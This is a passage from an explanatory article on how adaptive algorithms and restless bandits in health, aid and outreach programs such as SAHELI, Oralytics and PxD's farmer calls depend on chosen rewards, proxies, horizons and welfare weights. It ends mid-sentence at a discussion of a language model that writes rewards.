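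The reward also depended on equipment outside the team's control. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oralytics relied on an external system for its toothbrush data. When those data arrived malformed or late, Oralytics stored them but did not learn from them. This was wise because, if it had treated a missing record as zero seconds of brushing, it would have learned from technical failures as if participants had not brushed.

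A second trial is now under way, in which the system sends a prompt with a fixed probability of 50% and learns only when to send it. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the periods when they brushed, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had provided. Better timing should make prompts more useful, but it is another proxy, and these early figures don't include the effect on brushing. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial* lists the main outcome as the change in how well people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks. The trial is due to enroll 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

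Even accurate brushing data would not show whether teeth got healthier. Dental Nursing's *text messages encourage healthy oral habits among teens* describes a British trial of 4,680 pupils. Those who got a classroom lesson and twice-daily texts reported brushing more often after six months. Two years later, they had no less tooth decay or plaque than the others, although there was some evidence of a benefit among pupils eligible for free school meals. The pupils may have overstated their brushing, or the extra brushing may have been too little to matter. In either case, a system rewarded for reported brushing would have counted the texts as a success.

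### Thirty seconds of listening

The most extensive test of a proxy comes from India, where the nonprofit ARMMAN runs mMitra, a program that sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages matched to the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line. Many stop listening, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone some of them to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

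*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that ARMMAN and researchers from Google and Harvard built to choose whom to call. SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. The automated messages last a minute on average, and the system's reward for each woman each week is 1 if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds and 0 if she did not.

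This number is convenient because the phone company's records supply it for every woman every week at almost no cost, but it is rough. A woman who hears half of one message counts the same as a woman who hears all of several. Some of the women don't own the phone they use, and no one can tell from the records whether the woman herself was listening.

SAHELI uses a model called a restless bandit. Each woman is an "arm", or option the system can choose, and her state is either listening or not listening. The model is "restless" because women can move between these states from week to week whether or not anyone calls them. For each woman, the system needs the probability that she will listen next week in four cases, depending on whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call. A neural network trained on earlier participants' listening records estimates these probabilities from what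 she said at registration, including her age, education, income and number of children.

Suppose three women are not listening this week. A call would raise the first woman's chance of listening next week from 5% to 8%, the second's from 20% to 60% and the third's from 70% to 75%. The second woman is the best one to call, even though the first is least likely to listen. The calculation also includes later weeks, because a woman who starts listening may continue. Computing the exact best plan for thousands of women is impractical, so SAHELI uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. Imagine that the system earned a bonus for not calling a woman. Her index is the smallest bonus that would make calling her and not calling her equally good. A high index means that a call would greatly increase her future listening. Each week, health workers get a list of the women with the highest indexes, limited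 to the number they have time to call.

ARMMAN handled the burden of calls differently from Oralytics. It discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening had not changed. The system can select each woman only once, regardless of the expected gain in listening from selecting her again.

### How much more the women listened

The first field study divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. Mate and colleagues first reported it in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). In one group, health workers called the women the restless bandit had chosen, and in another they called women in turn. The third group got standard care, with no live calls. The researchers measured "engagement drops" by comparing each woman's listening in a given week with her listening at the start, then added up the drops over the study.

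The restless bandit group had 32.0% fewer drops than standard care (p = 0.044). Calling women in turn reduced drops by only 5.2%, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.740). The choice of whom to call seems to have mattered, although the direct comparison between the two calling methods was less certain (p = 0.098). The 32.0% reduction was small in absolute terms, at about 0.08 drops per woman, or one extra week of listening for every 12 women in the group.

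A later version of SAHELI was trained more directly to maximize the reward. In the original, engineers trained the neural network to predict women's listening as accurately as possible, then used the predictions to choose whom to call. In the newer version, they used decision-focused learning, which trains the network to produce the choices that lead to the most listening, even if some predictions become less accurate. In a trial with 3,000 women per group and 300 calls a week in each of the two calling groups, the newer method prevented 31% of the drops in listening seen under standard care, compared with 10% for the older one. This clear technical improvement also makes the choice of reward more important, because accurate prediction is no longer a separate aim and the whole system is now built to increase listening.

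### From listening to health behavior

ARMMAN had reason to think that listening was a good proxy. Earlier studies of mMitra found that women who listened regularly knew more about caring for themselves and their babies and had better health outcomes. But those studies don't establish that a woman who listens because of a live call will benefit in the same way.

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) was a first attempt to test whether calls that increased listening also improved women's health knowledge and habits, using cohorts that totaled 60,464 women. Calls clearly raised listening, which was the reward, by an average of 7.4 seconds per message over the next 12 messages. The researchers then surveyed women about their health knowledge and habits. To make an effect easier to detect, they focused on called women whose listening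 had risen relative to others' and paired each with a similar woman who had not been called. The difference in overall survey scores was still not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it remained unclear whether the calls had changed anything besides listening.

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran a second trial with 34,453 women and clearer questions. Health workers phoned about 35% of the women in one half, as chosen by SAHELI. The researchers also ran SAHELI on the other half to find the women it would have chosen, but nobody called them. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to asked both sets of women the same questions. These were some of the results, as average scores between 0 and 1:

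| Question | Not called | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills after delivery | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Baby's birth weight (2.5 or more counted as correct) | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 0.991 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Could name the pill for strengthening bones | 0.494 | 0.497 | 0.985 |

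The calcium result is the most encouraging, because taking a pill is a health behavior and the difference is about six percentage points. Iron use moved in the same direction. The researchers call that result statistically significant too, but its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The birth-weight result has the smallest p-value, and the researchers read it as a sign that mothers who received calls kept better track of their babies' health. The scoring doesn't fit that reading well, because a mother who correctly remembered a low birth weight got no credit. Almost every mother in both groups also said she knew the weight. The question seems to have measured whether babies were heavier, or whether their mothers said so, more than what mothers knew.

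Several things weaken the evidence. The researchers tabulated 22 questions, so about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the calls had no effect. Only calcium and birth weight did, and neither would pass a standard correction for testing so many questions. The scores also come from only the first two of the trial's three cohorts. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant difference in the third, and suggest that its members already listened so much that a little more made no difference. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results.

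The answers were also self-reported, and nobody counted the pills. A woman who has talked to a health worker and heard more messages about calcium knows which answer the interviewer hopes for, so the calls might have changed women's answers more than their pill-taking. Interviewers tried to reach 3,024 women, and 1,554 (51%) completed the interview. The rest might have answered differently. The "called" group included only women who had picked up the health worker's call, whereas the comparison group included some who wouldn't have. Women who answer such calls may also be more diligent about their pills. The researchers matched women in the two groups by their Whittle indexes, which may remove some of that difference but probably not all.

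The trial makes it somewhat more likely that SAHELI's calls improve health behavior. It is weaker evidence on whether listening is a good *reward*, because the health worker's call could have helped directly, by giving a woman the chance to ask about her pills, and the extra listening might have contributed little. Both groups were equally able to name the pill for strengthening bones, which gives some reason to doubt that the messages' information made the difference. If the conversation itself is what helps, health workers should call the women who would gain most from talking to them, and those may not be the women whose listening a call would increase.

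Comparing calls with no calls cannot settle this. A better test would give two groups of women the same number of calls. In one group, calls would go to the women expected to gain most in listening, and in the other, to women chosen at random or by medical need. The test would then check who was taking their pills. If the women chosen for listening also did best on health, ARMMAN would have good reason to keep its reward. Otherwise, it could replace the reward or have language models help its staff adjust the system's priorities, an approach that Verma and colleagues mention among recent research.

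## What changes when a campaign learns as it runs

SAHELI's designers trained it on earlier participants' records before it chose whom to call. An adaptive campaign also learns from the people it is contacting now, so its operators must decide what to reward and what the learning is for.

An agency testing several messages might want to measure each message's effect precisely, do the best it can for the people it is contacting now, or find the best message for everyone it will contact later. *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) argues that standard experiments suit the first aim and bandit algorithms the second, and proposes a method for the third.

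### Dividing the same 600 people

Suppose an agency has tried messages A, B and C on a few hundred people and is about to contact 600 more. Based on the results so far, A has a 60% probability of being the best, B 30% and C 10%.

If the goal is precise measurement, the campaign should send each message to 200 people. An estimate becomes more reliable as more people get the message, and an equal split keeps any message from reaching too few people.

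A campaign whose priority is the people it is contacting could use Thompson sampling, a 1933 method that gives each message a share of contacts equal to its probability of being best. The software usually starts by treating all messages alike. After each wave, it works out which success rates are plausible for each message, draws one rate at random for each, records which message has the highest, and repeats this thousands of times. A message that has the highest rate in 60% of the draws gets 60% of the next wave. As evidence grows that one message is best, its share approaches 100%.

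That is a poor way to find the best message for later. Once A's probability reaches 90%, only a tenth of each wave gets another message, so the agency learns little about whether B is better. Kasy illustrates this with a two-round example in *Experiments for Policy Choice* (Phenomenal World, 2019). Giving everyone in the second round the first round's winner is best for those people, but splitting them between the top two gives a better chance of choosing correctly afterward.

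Kasy and Sautmann's method, exploration sampling, makes each message's share proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of being best:

- A: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- B: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- C: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

These add up to 0.54, and dividing each by the total gives shares of about 44%, 39% and 17%. The formula gives larger shares to messages whose standing is still in doubt, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The leader also never gets more than half of a wave, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. If the probabilities were 90%, 7% and 3%, A would get 49% of the next wave, whereas Thompson sampling would give it 90%.

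To see what each choice costs, suppose the messages' true success rates are 20%, 18% and 12%, which the agency doesn't know:

| Aim | Rule | A | B | C | Expected sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure every message precisely | Equal split | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Do best for current recipients | Thompson sampling | 360 | 180 | 60 | 112 |
| Find the best message for later | Exploration sampling | 267 | 233 | 100 | 107 |

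With an equal split, 12 fewer people sign up in this wave than with Thompson sampling. Those 12 people miss out, while the information gained mostly helps others. If this were the last wave, sending everyone A would get even more sign-ups than Thompson sampling, which keeps testing because the results can help later waves.

A campaign can also serve people it isn't currently contacting, including future recipients and critics. Esposito and Sautmann (2022), in *Adaptive Experiments for Policy Choice*, note that an adaptive experiment is less convincing to a hostile audience. Someone who always expected one option to do well can object that hardly anyone got it, and splitting people equally among the options answers that objection better. So when an agency picks an aim, it also picks whom the campaign serves: the people it is contacting now, the people it will contact next year, or the people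 who will want to argue about the results.

### How much the learning has gained

Kasy and Sautmann tried exploration sampling in the Indian state of Odisha with a nonprofit now called PxD. PxD and the state's agriculture department run a free phone service that advises farmers. PxD wanted to know which way of making automated calls would enroll the most rice farmers from government lists of phone numbers. The six options combined a morning or evening call with a text message an hour ahead, a text a day ahead, or no text. A call counted as a success if the farmer answered all five enrollment questions.

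The trial began in June 2019 and ran for 17 waves, one every other day. The share of phone numbers assigned to each call method shifted along the way. *Adaptive Treatment Assignment for Policy Choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2019), the trial's public registration, gives the final tally. Of 10,000 phone numbers, 3,931 got a 10 a.m. call with a text an hour ahead, and only 366 got an evening call with no text.

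PxD's *Adaptive Treatment Assignment of Outreach Enrollment Calls* reports that about 19% of farmers who got a morning call with a text an hour ahead enrolled. Across all six options, 18% enrolled, compared with an estimated 17.2% if PxD had split the calls equally, a gain of about 80 farmers. The winning option had roughly a 75% chance of being the best, which seems good enough for choosing when to make a phone call.

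Esposito and Sautmann used the same method in Kenya to choose among six automated calls that encourage parents to read with their children. NewGlobe, the organization running the calls, had time for only two waves. After the first, the algorithm gave each call between 0% and 39% of the second wave, dropping an option completely after a single wave. Parents who got the winning call started the reading exercises 8.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the worst call.

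In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the adaptive design ended with an average 93% probability that the chosen call was the best, compared with 86% for an equal split. The benefit looks more modest when measured by the expected loss from choosing wrongly, which *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) defines as each option's shortfall from the best, multiplied by the chance of choosing it. For example, a design with a 30% chance of picking a message that is two points worse would have an expected loss of 0.6 points. In Kenya, adaptive testing cut the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.02 percentage points, so NewGlobe could expect to lose little with either design.

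Adaptive testing can also do worse than an equal split. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, wanted a rule for which charity to show to which kind of person. In their simulations, data from an equal split produced a better rule than data from standard adaptive methods, including exploration sampling. They suspect that those methods dropped some charities too early. Matching charities to people is harder than picking one winner, so the result doesn't contradict the Kenyan one. The theory is also weaker than it first appeared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats as withdrawn one of the original paper's claims about how fast the expected loss shrinks. An agency would be wise to simulate its own campaign before assuming a learning rule will help.

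### Learning first, then checking

*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) used adaptive testing only to draw up a shortlist. The study recruited 15,292 people through Facebook advertisements. A chatbot showed them true and false posts about preventing and treating COVID-19 and asked whether they would share each one, publicly or privately. The aim was to find messages that discourage people from sharing false posts but not true ones.

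That aim contains two goals, and the algorithm needed a single number. The researchers scored each person as follows:

Y = −M + 0.5T

M is how many times the person agreed to share a false post, and T is how many times they agreed to share a true one. After receiving a message, each person saw two false posts and two true ones and could share each in two ways, so M and T each range from 0 to 4. Someone who shares everything scores −2, someone who shares nothing scores 0, and someone who shares only the true posts, in both ways, scores 2.

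The 0.5 reflects a judgment that sharing a falsehood may do more harm than sharing a truth does good. This is reasonable during a pandemic, but it has a large effect on the scores. In the second stage of the study, people who got no message averaged about −0.4, which is worse than they would have scored by sharing nothing. If true and false posts had counted equally, their average would have been well above zero, because they were more willing to share the true ones. A health department that relies on the public to pass on its advice might want a different weight. The researchers registered the measure in advance and examined alternatives.

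In the first stage, 4,761 people each got one of 40 combinations of a message and a label on the false posts. A form of Thompson sampling assigned more people to the combinations that had worked for similar participants. The average score was −0.445, against an estimated −0.456 under an equal split, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.743). Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have favored combinations that only appeared to work early on.

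For the second stage, they recruited 10,531 new people and stopped adapting, so each person had a fixed, equal chance of getting one of the most promising options or no message. The outcome was what people said they would share rather than what they later shared. A nudge to think about whether posts are accurate reduced the sharing of false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9%. Fact-check labels and links to related articles, which social media platforms use, had almost no effect.

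*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) reanalyzes the data to find how soon the researchers could have identified the best option. Ordinary statistical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. An official who checks the results every week and stops as soon as one option looks best will mistake chance for a real difference more often than the test's stated error rate. Molitor instead calculates a range for each option's average score that is valid at every point in the trial simultaneously. An option is eliminated when the top of its range falls below the bottom of another option's range.

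Apart from the post labels, Molitor compared eight conditions, seven with a message and one without. Training videos and tips from the fact-checker AfricaCheck were dropped after about 1,000 people. Another message was dropped after about 4,000, one more after about 11,000, and the no-message condition after about 13,000. The accuracy nudge, Facebook's tips and a pledge remained at the end.

So the researchers could have spared many people the weakest messages, but even with 15,292 participants they could not identify a single best message. The pledge may have stayed in contention partly because the second stage had no pledge group, so hardly any new evidence about it came in. A campaign that stops sending a message early also loses the chance to learn that dropping it was a mistake. Molitor's method also assumes that a message works equally well throughout the campaign, which would be false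 if people tired of it.

New York City's Department of Finance took part in a similar two-stage test, one of the few government cases. The city can boot (clamp) the cars of drivers with unpaid parking fines, and it wanted an email that would get drivers to deal with their fines before that happened. In *Behavioral case study #2*, researchers who worked with the department describe writing nine new emails and testing them, along with a comparison email, on online workers using a simulated inbox. The workers said whether a subject line looked like a high priority, and the researchers checked whether they knew where to click. Of about 1,600 observations, the first 450 were split equally, the next 850 were assigned by a form of Thompson sampling, and the rest went to the comparison email.

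The three best emails were all new, but unforeseen legal and practical constraints kept the city from using them. The team wrote two close variants and tested them on real drivers in an ordinary randomized trial, where they raised engagement by around 8 to 10%. No algorithm chose what a driver received, and the department could read and approve each email before the trial, as it would any other letter. However, the learning happened on online workers with a simulated inbox, and their ratings and clicks were only a proxy for what drivers would do about real fines.

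### A reward that came before the effect

Job-search help takes longer to work than an email. *An adaptive targeted field experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied Syrian refugees and local jobseekers in Jordan. The International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian nonprofit, ran the program in 2019 with 3,770 participants. The study compared a cash grant of about $92, information on interviews and workers' rights, and a "nudge" of a planning calendar and reminders. A control group got a basic leaflet and a few dollars.

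The researchers mainly wanted to get participants into work, but they also wanted to measure what each kind of help did. They adjusted Thompson sampling to serve both aims:

share = (1 − γ) × p + γ/k

Here k is the number of options and γ (gamma) is the fraction of people the algorithm splits equally among them. A γ of 0 gives pure Thompson sampling, and a γ of 1 gives an ordinary trial. With γ at 0.2 and four options, each option kept at least a 5% share. In the earlier example with three messages, the same γ would lower A's share from 60% to about 55% and raise C's from 10% to about 15%.

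Caria and colleagues treat the choice of γ as partly ethical. They count vulnerable participants as a reason for a lower γ, and a large population that will later benefit from the findings as a reason for a higher one. They are unusually explicit about this, since in most software such a number would look like a technical default.

The reward was whether a person had paid work six weeks after getting help. None of the three kinds of help had a significant effect by then. The algorithm favored the nudge at first, shifted away from it after week 20, and finished with a nearly equal split overall. Participants did no better than they would have in an ordinary trial. The algorithm found clearer differences in some groups, and by the last week it was giving cash to almost 60% of newly enrolled Syrian women with less schooling and no work experience. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement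 in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) reanalyzed the data with fewer assumptions. Its estimates were generally more cautious, but it confirmed that matching the help to the person improved employment among Syrians.

The larger effects appeared after the period the algorithm tracked. Four months after the grant, employment among Syrians who got cash was 3.8 percentage points (about 70%) higher than in the control group. The other two kinds of help had raised Syrians' employment at two months, but by four months their effects were weaker and no longer significant. None of the three raised employment among Jordanians.

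Caria and colleagues then simulated the same algorithm with employment at two months as its reward. They estimated that 13.4% of participants would have been in work, compared with 12.4% under an equal split and 11.2% with no help. The algorithm would therefore have nearly doubled the program's gain over no help, from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. It had performed worse in the actual program because the date its designers chose for measuring results gave it little to learn from.

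Waiting longer to measure results leaves less time to adapt, because the algorithm cannot adjust until the first results come in. Enrollment lasted about 42 weeks. With a reward measured at four months, roughly 40% of that time would have passed before the first adjustment, and everyone who joined in the meantime would have been assigned by an equal split.

Timing may not be the whole explanation, either. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Quinn, Caria and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, points out that a stranger made the six-week calls, while the staff member who had enrolled the person made the later ones. Refugees may have been readier to mention informal work to someone they knew, so the algorithm may have missed the effect of cash partly because of who made the calls. Among Syrians in the control group, reported employment was 2.7% at six weeks, 9.1% at two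 months and 5.2% at four months, which would be an odd pattern if all the surveys were measuring the same thing.

### Approving a rule instead of a letter

An official who signs off on a letter knows what people will receive. In an adaptive campaign, the official can read every message and still not know how many people will get each one, or which people, because the official is approving a rule for assigning messages. An instruction such as "use exploration sampling to raise enrollment" leaves most of that rule unspecified.

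People have to write the options that an adaptive campaign chooses among. In Odisha, PxD's staff chose the six calls, drawing on pilots and earlier campaigns. They considered opening the call with a jingle but left it out, so the trial could not show whether jingles work. Likewise, an algorithm that chooses among letters will never select automatic payment of a benefit. New York's experience is a reason to have lawyers review the options before the learning starts, and that review is essential when a campaign adapts on real recipients.

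The algorithm can respond only to effects that appear within the time horizon it is given. In Jordan, no intervention appeared to work at first, but cash appeared to work a few weeks later. An official could easily approve a rule to "maximize employment" without noticing that employment would be measured at six weeks.

Officials also need to know how often the rule updates. Frequent updates move people away from weak messages sooner, but each one relies on a smaller, noisier batch of data and leaves less time for anyone to review the results. PxD's waves gave its staff a pause every other day, and NewGlobe had one pause in the whole trial. A system that updates after every response has no pauses unless someone builds them in.

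A campaign that learns as it runs also needs a stopping point. Kasy and Sautmann fixed theirs in advance, at 10,000 phone numbers. A campaign could instead stop when one message reaches a set probability of being best, or when a method like Molitor's has ruled out the rest. Without a stopping point, officials lose the pause for review that an ordinary trial gives them. The right level of certainty depends on the stakes. A 75% chance of having the best call time is fine, but an agency might want more certainty before settling on how it warns people about losing their cars.

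### Whether a fixed rule is more accountable

A defender of adaptive campaigns could reply that officials have always changed campaigns midway, often without recording why. A rule written beforehand treats people with the same recorded characteristics alike, doesn't favor an official's preferred message, and lets outsiders check whether the agency followed it. Checking is easier if the system logs its assignment probabilities.

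The Odisha trial supports this. Kasy and Sautmann registered the menu, the outcome, the update rule and the stopping point the day before the calls began. That left a better record than most ordinary mailings do, and anyone can compare the plan with what happened. For example, the plan put the evening calls at 7 p.m., but the final tally lists them at 6:30.

The Jordan trial is a harder case for the defender. Before it began, the researchers asked 20 International Rescue Committee staff to predict how many people in each group would have work after six weeks. Both the local staff and the senior staff in New York expected cash to do best. If they had acted on that view, more refugees would have received the help that turned out to work. The rule worked as designed, so a Syrian woman who spent her grant on medical bills counted as a failure if she had no job six weeks later, though a caseworker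 could have seen why that was wrong.

Local staff typically forecast that 20% of people who got cash would be working within six weeks, several times the true figure. An agency that trusted that forecast might have spent far too much on grants. One correct ranking is also weak evidence that staff would usually beat an algorithm.

The defender is right about how a rule is applied, because writing it down protects people from favoritism and makes departures visible. But the point does not extend to what the rule is for. A written rule can still have a badly chosen reward, menu or horizon, and it can hide who chose them, since the person who typed "six weeks" into a settings file may never have thought of it as policy. For a preset rule to be more accountable than a series of human decisions, the agency would have to publish those settings with the name of the official who approved each one,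 and give someone the power to halt the campaign.

Agencies can also avoid choosing between the two. The teams in New York and in Kenya and Nigeria used an algorithm to narrow the options, then stopped it and tested a few fixed messages that anyone could read. This takes longer, and some people in the second stage get a weaker message, or none, so that the comparison is fair. For an annual benefit reminder, the delay does little harm. In an outbreak that may be over in weeks, an agency might have to let the algorithm keep choosing messages for the public. It then needs to review the algorithm's settings as carefully as it used to review the letter.

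## Whose response counts when messages are personalized

An adaptive trial usually ends with one message that an agency can send to everyone, including people it doesn't suit. A text about clinic hours may help a parent who already wants the vaccine but not one who worries about side effects. Personalization is meant to address such differences, but the word covers three practices that affect the target behavior in different ways.

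### Three kinds of personalization

A health department can send people different messages to encourage the same behavior. In a flu campaign, it might text a commuter about a pharmacy near the station and a retired man about a clinic with parking. Both texts ask for the same shot by the same date, so the target behavior is still the one officials set.

A program can also give people different chances of being contacted, as SAHELI does when it picks which women health workers will phone. The stated target still covers every woman in the program, but this selection narrows whom it covers in practice, because women for whom the software predicts little improvement get only the automated messages.

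A program can set different target behaviors for different people. A stop-smoking service might ask one smoker to quit this month and another, whom it expects to fail at quitting, to cut down to five cigarettes a day. If software decides which smoker gets which request, it is setting the targets. It may also shift toward easier targets. If its reward counts both quitting and cutting down as successes, it will tend to ask more and more people only to cut down.

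An official who approves "personalization" may be thinking only of varying the wording between recipients. Data protection law limits some uses of personal data, but the official can't tell from the law which personalization practices the system follows.

### How a total ranks people

Most campaigns report a total, such as the number of people vaccinated. An agency that wants to maximize this total but can't contact everyone ranks people by how strongly they respond. Maximizing the total is therefore less neutral than it looks, even though everyone counts once.

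Suppose a health department can make 1,000 calls. Each call raises the chance of vaccination by 4 percentage points for someone in group X and by 2 points for someone in group Y, and both groups have enough unvaccinated members to receive all the calls. Calling only group X would produce 40 extra vaccinations, calling only group Y would produce 20, and splitting the calls equally would produce 30. A system built to maximize total uptake will call only group X, even if people in group Y respond less because they live farther from a clinic or can't leave work.

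The department could make a vaccination in group Y count for more. The system would then maximize

w_X × 0.04 × n_X + w_Y × 0.02 × n_Y

where n_X and n_Y are the numbers of calls to each group. The numbers w_X and w_Y are welfare weights, which state how much one person's gain counts against another's in the objective. A call to group Y is worth more only if w_Y × 0.02 exceeds w_X × 0.04, so the system calls only group X unless group Y's weight is more than twice group X's. A system with no stated weights still has them, all equal to 1.

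In a formula like this, a small change in the weights can move every call from one group to the other. If group Y's weight is 1.9 times group X's, every call goes to group X, and at 2.1 times every call goes to group Y. An official who wants both groups to get some calls needs a different rule, such as a minimum number of calls for each group or a formula in which each further gain to a group counts for less.

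The department might give group Y a higher weight for either of two reasons. People in group Y may be more likely to die of flu, so each vaccination prevents more deaths. The weight then corrects for using vaccinations as a proxy for deaths prevented. Or the department may believe that people whom the health service has treated badly should come first even when the health benefit is equal. Auditors can sometimes infer the weights from past decisions, but they can't recover the reason unless somebody recorded it.

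### Reminders for students

A large trial shows how much people's responses differ in practice. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 tested reminders to renew an application for federal financial aid. Community college students got either the usual emails alone or the usual emails plus extra texts and emails. One text warned students that they would probably pay more for college next year if they didn't renew. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analyzed the results for over 53,000 students. The extra reminders raised the share who renewed by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

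The researchers then asked whom the university should remind if it could reach only half of the students. Nobody ran these alternatives. Because the trial had assigned reminders at random, the researchers could estimate from the 2017 data what each rule would have achieved:

| Half of the students to remind | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to renew without a reminder | Less than a third |
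| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated directly from their characteristics | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated from their chance of renewing anyway | About 75% |

Choosing the students least likely to renew is common in practice and sounds fair, but it did worse than drawing names at random.

The most successful rule used a simple model in which a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing (the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing) by the same factor. If a reminder raises the odds by 40%, a 5% chance of renewing rises to 6.9%, a 50% chance to 58.3%, and a 90% chance to 92.6%. Students in the middle gain most because a small prompt is enough for them. Some of the others had dropped out of college during the year, and reminders had less effect on them.

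By a rough calculation from the published figures, a reminder raised renewal by about 4 percentage points in the half of students least likely to renew and by about 10 points in the other half. Reminding the less likely half first would therefore make sense only if the university valued a renewal in that half at least roughly two and a half times as much as one in the other half.

That might be justified. The deadline wasn't binding, so the analysis treats a student who would otherwise have renewed in July the same as one who would never have renewed. If the less likely half contains more students who would have lost their aid completely, each renewal in that half is probably worth more.

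Athey and colleagues suggest either giving such students more weight or using the estimates to identify those the reminders don't help, then designing something better for them. A new design seems more useful for someone who has left college, since she may need a conversation about coming back more than a tenth text. The researchers also point out that reminders are cheap and did no visible harm, so a college can send them to everyone.

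### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

A program that hands out money can't avoid the choice as easily. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied grants of about $1,000 that GiveDirectly, a nonprofit Niehaus co-founded, gave to households in western Kenya. Each grant equaled about three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending. The trial covered 653 villages, some of which were randomly chosen to get the program. Only the 35 to 40% of households with thatched roofs were eligible.

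The researchers used 16 kinds of facts recorded before the grants, such as household size and major possessions, to predict how much each of 4,749 eligible households would consume without a grant and how much a grant would raise its consumption. They split the households into five groups and made each group's predictions with a model trained on the other four, so that no household's own results affected its prediction. They then compared the half they predicted would be poorest with the half they predicted would gain most, though a household could be in both.

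The poorest half of households consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most from the grants, but the grants raised consumption 64% more in the half that gained most. Larger households tended to gain more from a grant, but they also tended to be households that would have been better off than smaller ones even without it. Households headed by middle-aged adults were more likely to be among those that gained most, and those headed by young or old people among the poorest. On an index of food security, poorer households gained more, but that index is closer to a per-person measure, which makes gains in large households look smaller.

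To decide who should get the money, the researchers needed a rule for how much an extra dollar counts at different levels of consumption. A familiar rule measures gains by the logarithm of consumption. If a household's consumption rises from 100 to 120, its gain is ln(120/100), or 0.18. If a better-off household goes from 200 to 230, its gain is 0.14, so the poorer household gets priority even though its consumption rises by less. If the better-off household would reach 250, its gain is 0.22 and it gets priority. The logarithm sets welfare weights automatically, so a small gain counts about twice as much for someone who consumes half as much.

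Haushofer and colleagues tried a range of curves, from one with no extra concern for the poor to ones with a strong preference for redistribution. For the main financial outcomes, the best allocation always included at least as many of the households that gained most as of the poorest households. They concluded that choosing households only by poverty was generally unattractive, even for a planner with "highly redistributive" preferences. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, makes an exception for planners with "extremely redistributive" preferences. The data can show the trade-offs, but someone still has to decide how redistributive to be.

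Every household in the analysis lived under a thatched roof, so the finding concerns priorities among poor people and is no argument for giving the money to the well-off. The researchers also suggest that a government could give cash to those who gain most from it while using other programs to remove whatever holds the poorest back. The result depends on the prediction method. Simpler regression models selected households that were somewhat poorer but gained much less, mainly because the models wrongly predicted large gains for them. Changing the method could therefore change which families receive money, even if the stated policy stayed the same.

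An agency can also protect the worst-off people without specifying in advance who they are. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) proposes maximizing the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of people. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, while values close to 0 count only the very worst-off. Suppose four people would have incomes of 10, 10, 30 and 50 under one policy, and 14, 14, 26 and 36 under another. The first policy has the higher ordinary average, 25 compared with 22.5. With α at 0.5, only the lowest two incomes count, and the second policy is better because they average 14 instead of 10.

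Fan and colleagues applied the idea to data from a US job-training experiment. Policies designed for the overall average or the bottom 80% could leave the bottom 25% substantially worse off than policies designed for them.

### Turning a written request into a reward

Most health workers would ask for more calls to older mothers, or to women who never finished school, rather than write a priority as a formula. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that turns such requests into rewards, with the ARMMAN calling program as the test case.

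A person types a request. A language model receives it with a list of the facts recorded about each woman, and writes candidate rewards as code. The system simulates a program of calls under each candidate and summarizes which groups of women listen. The language model uses the summaries to choose the reward that seems to fit the request best, then uses that reward as an example when writing the next batch.

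Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests, all in English, in a simulation based on records of 7,668 mothers. No health worker made a call because of the system. For each request, the researchers treated a reward of their own as the right answer. A system scored 1 if it did as well as that reward and 0 if it did no better than choosing women at random. DLM averaged 0.93, compared with 0.87 when the language model got no feedback from simulations. The usual reward, which counts every woman's listening equally, averaged 0.57.

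High scores can coexist with very different welfare weights. For a request to favor older women, the researchers' reward was

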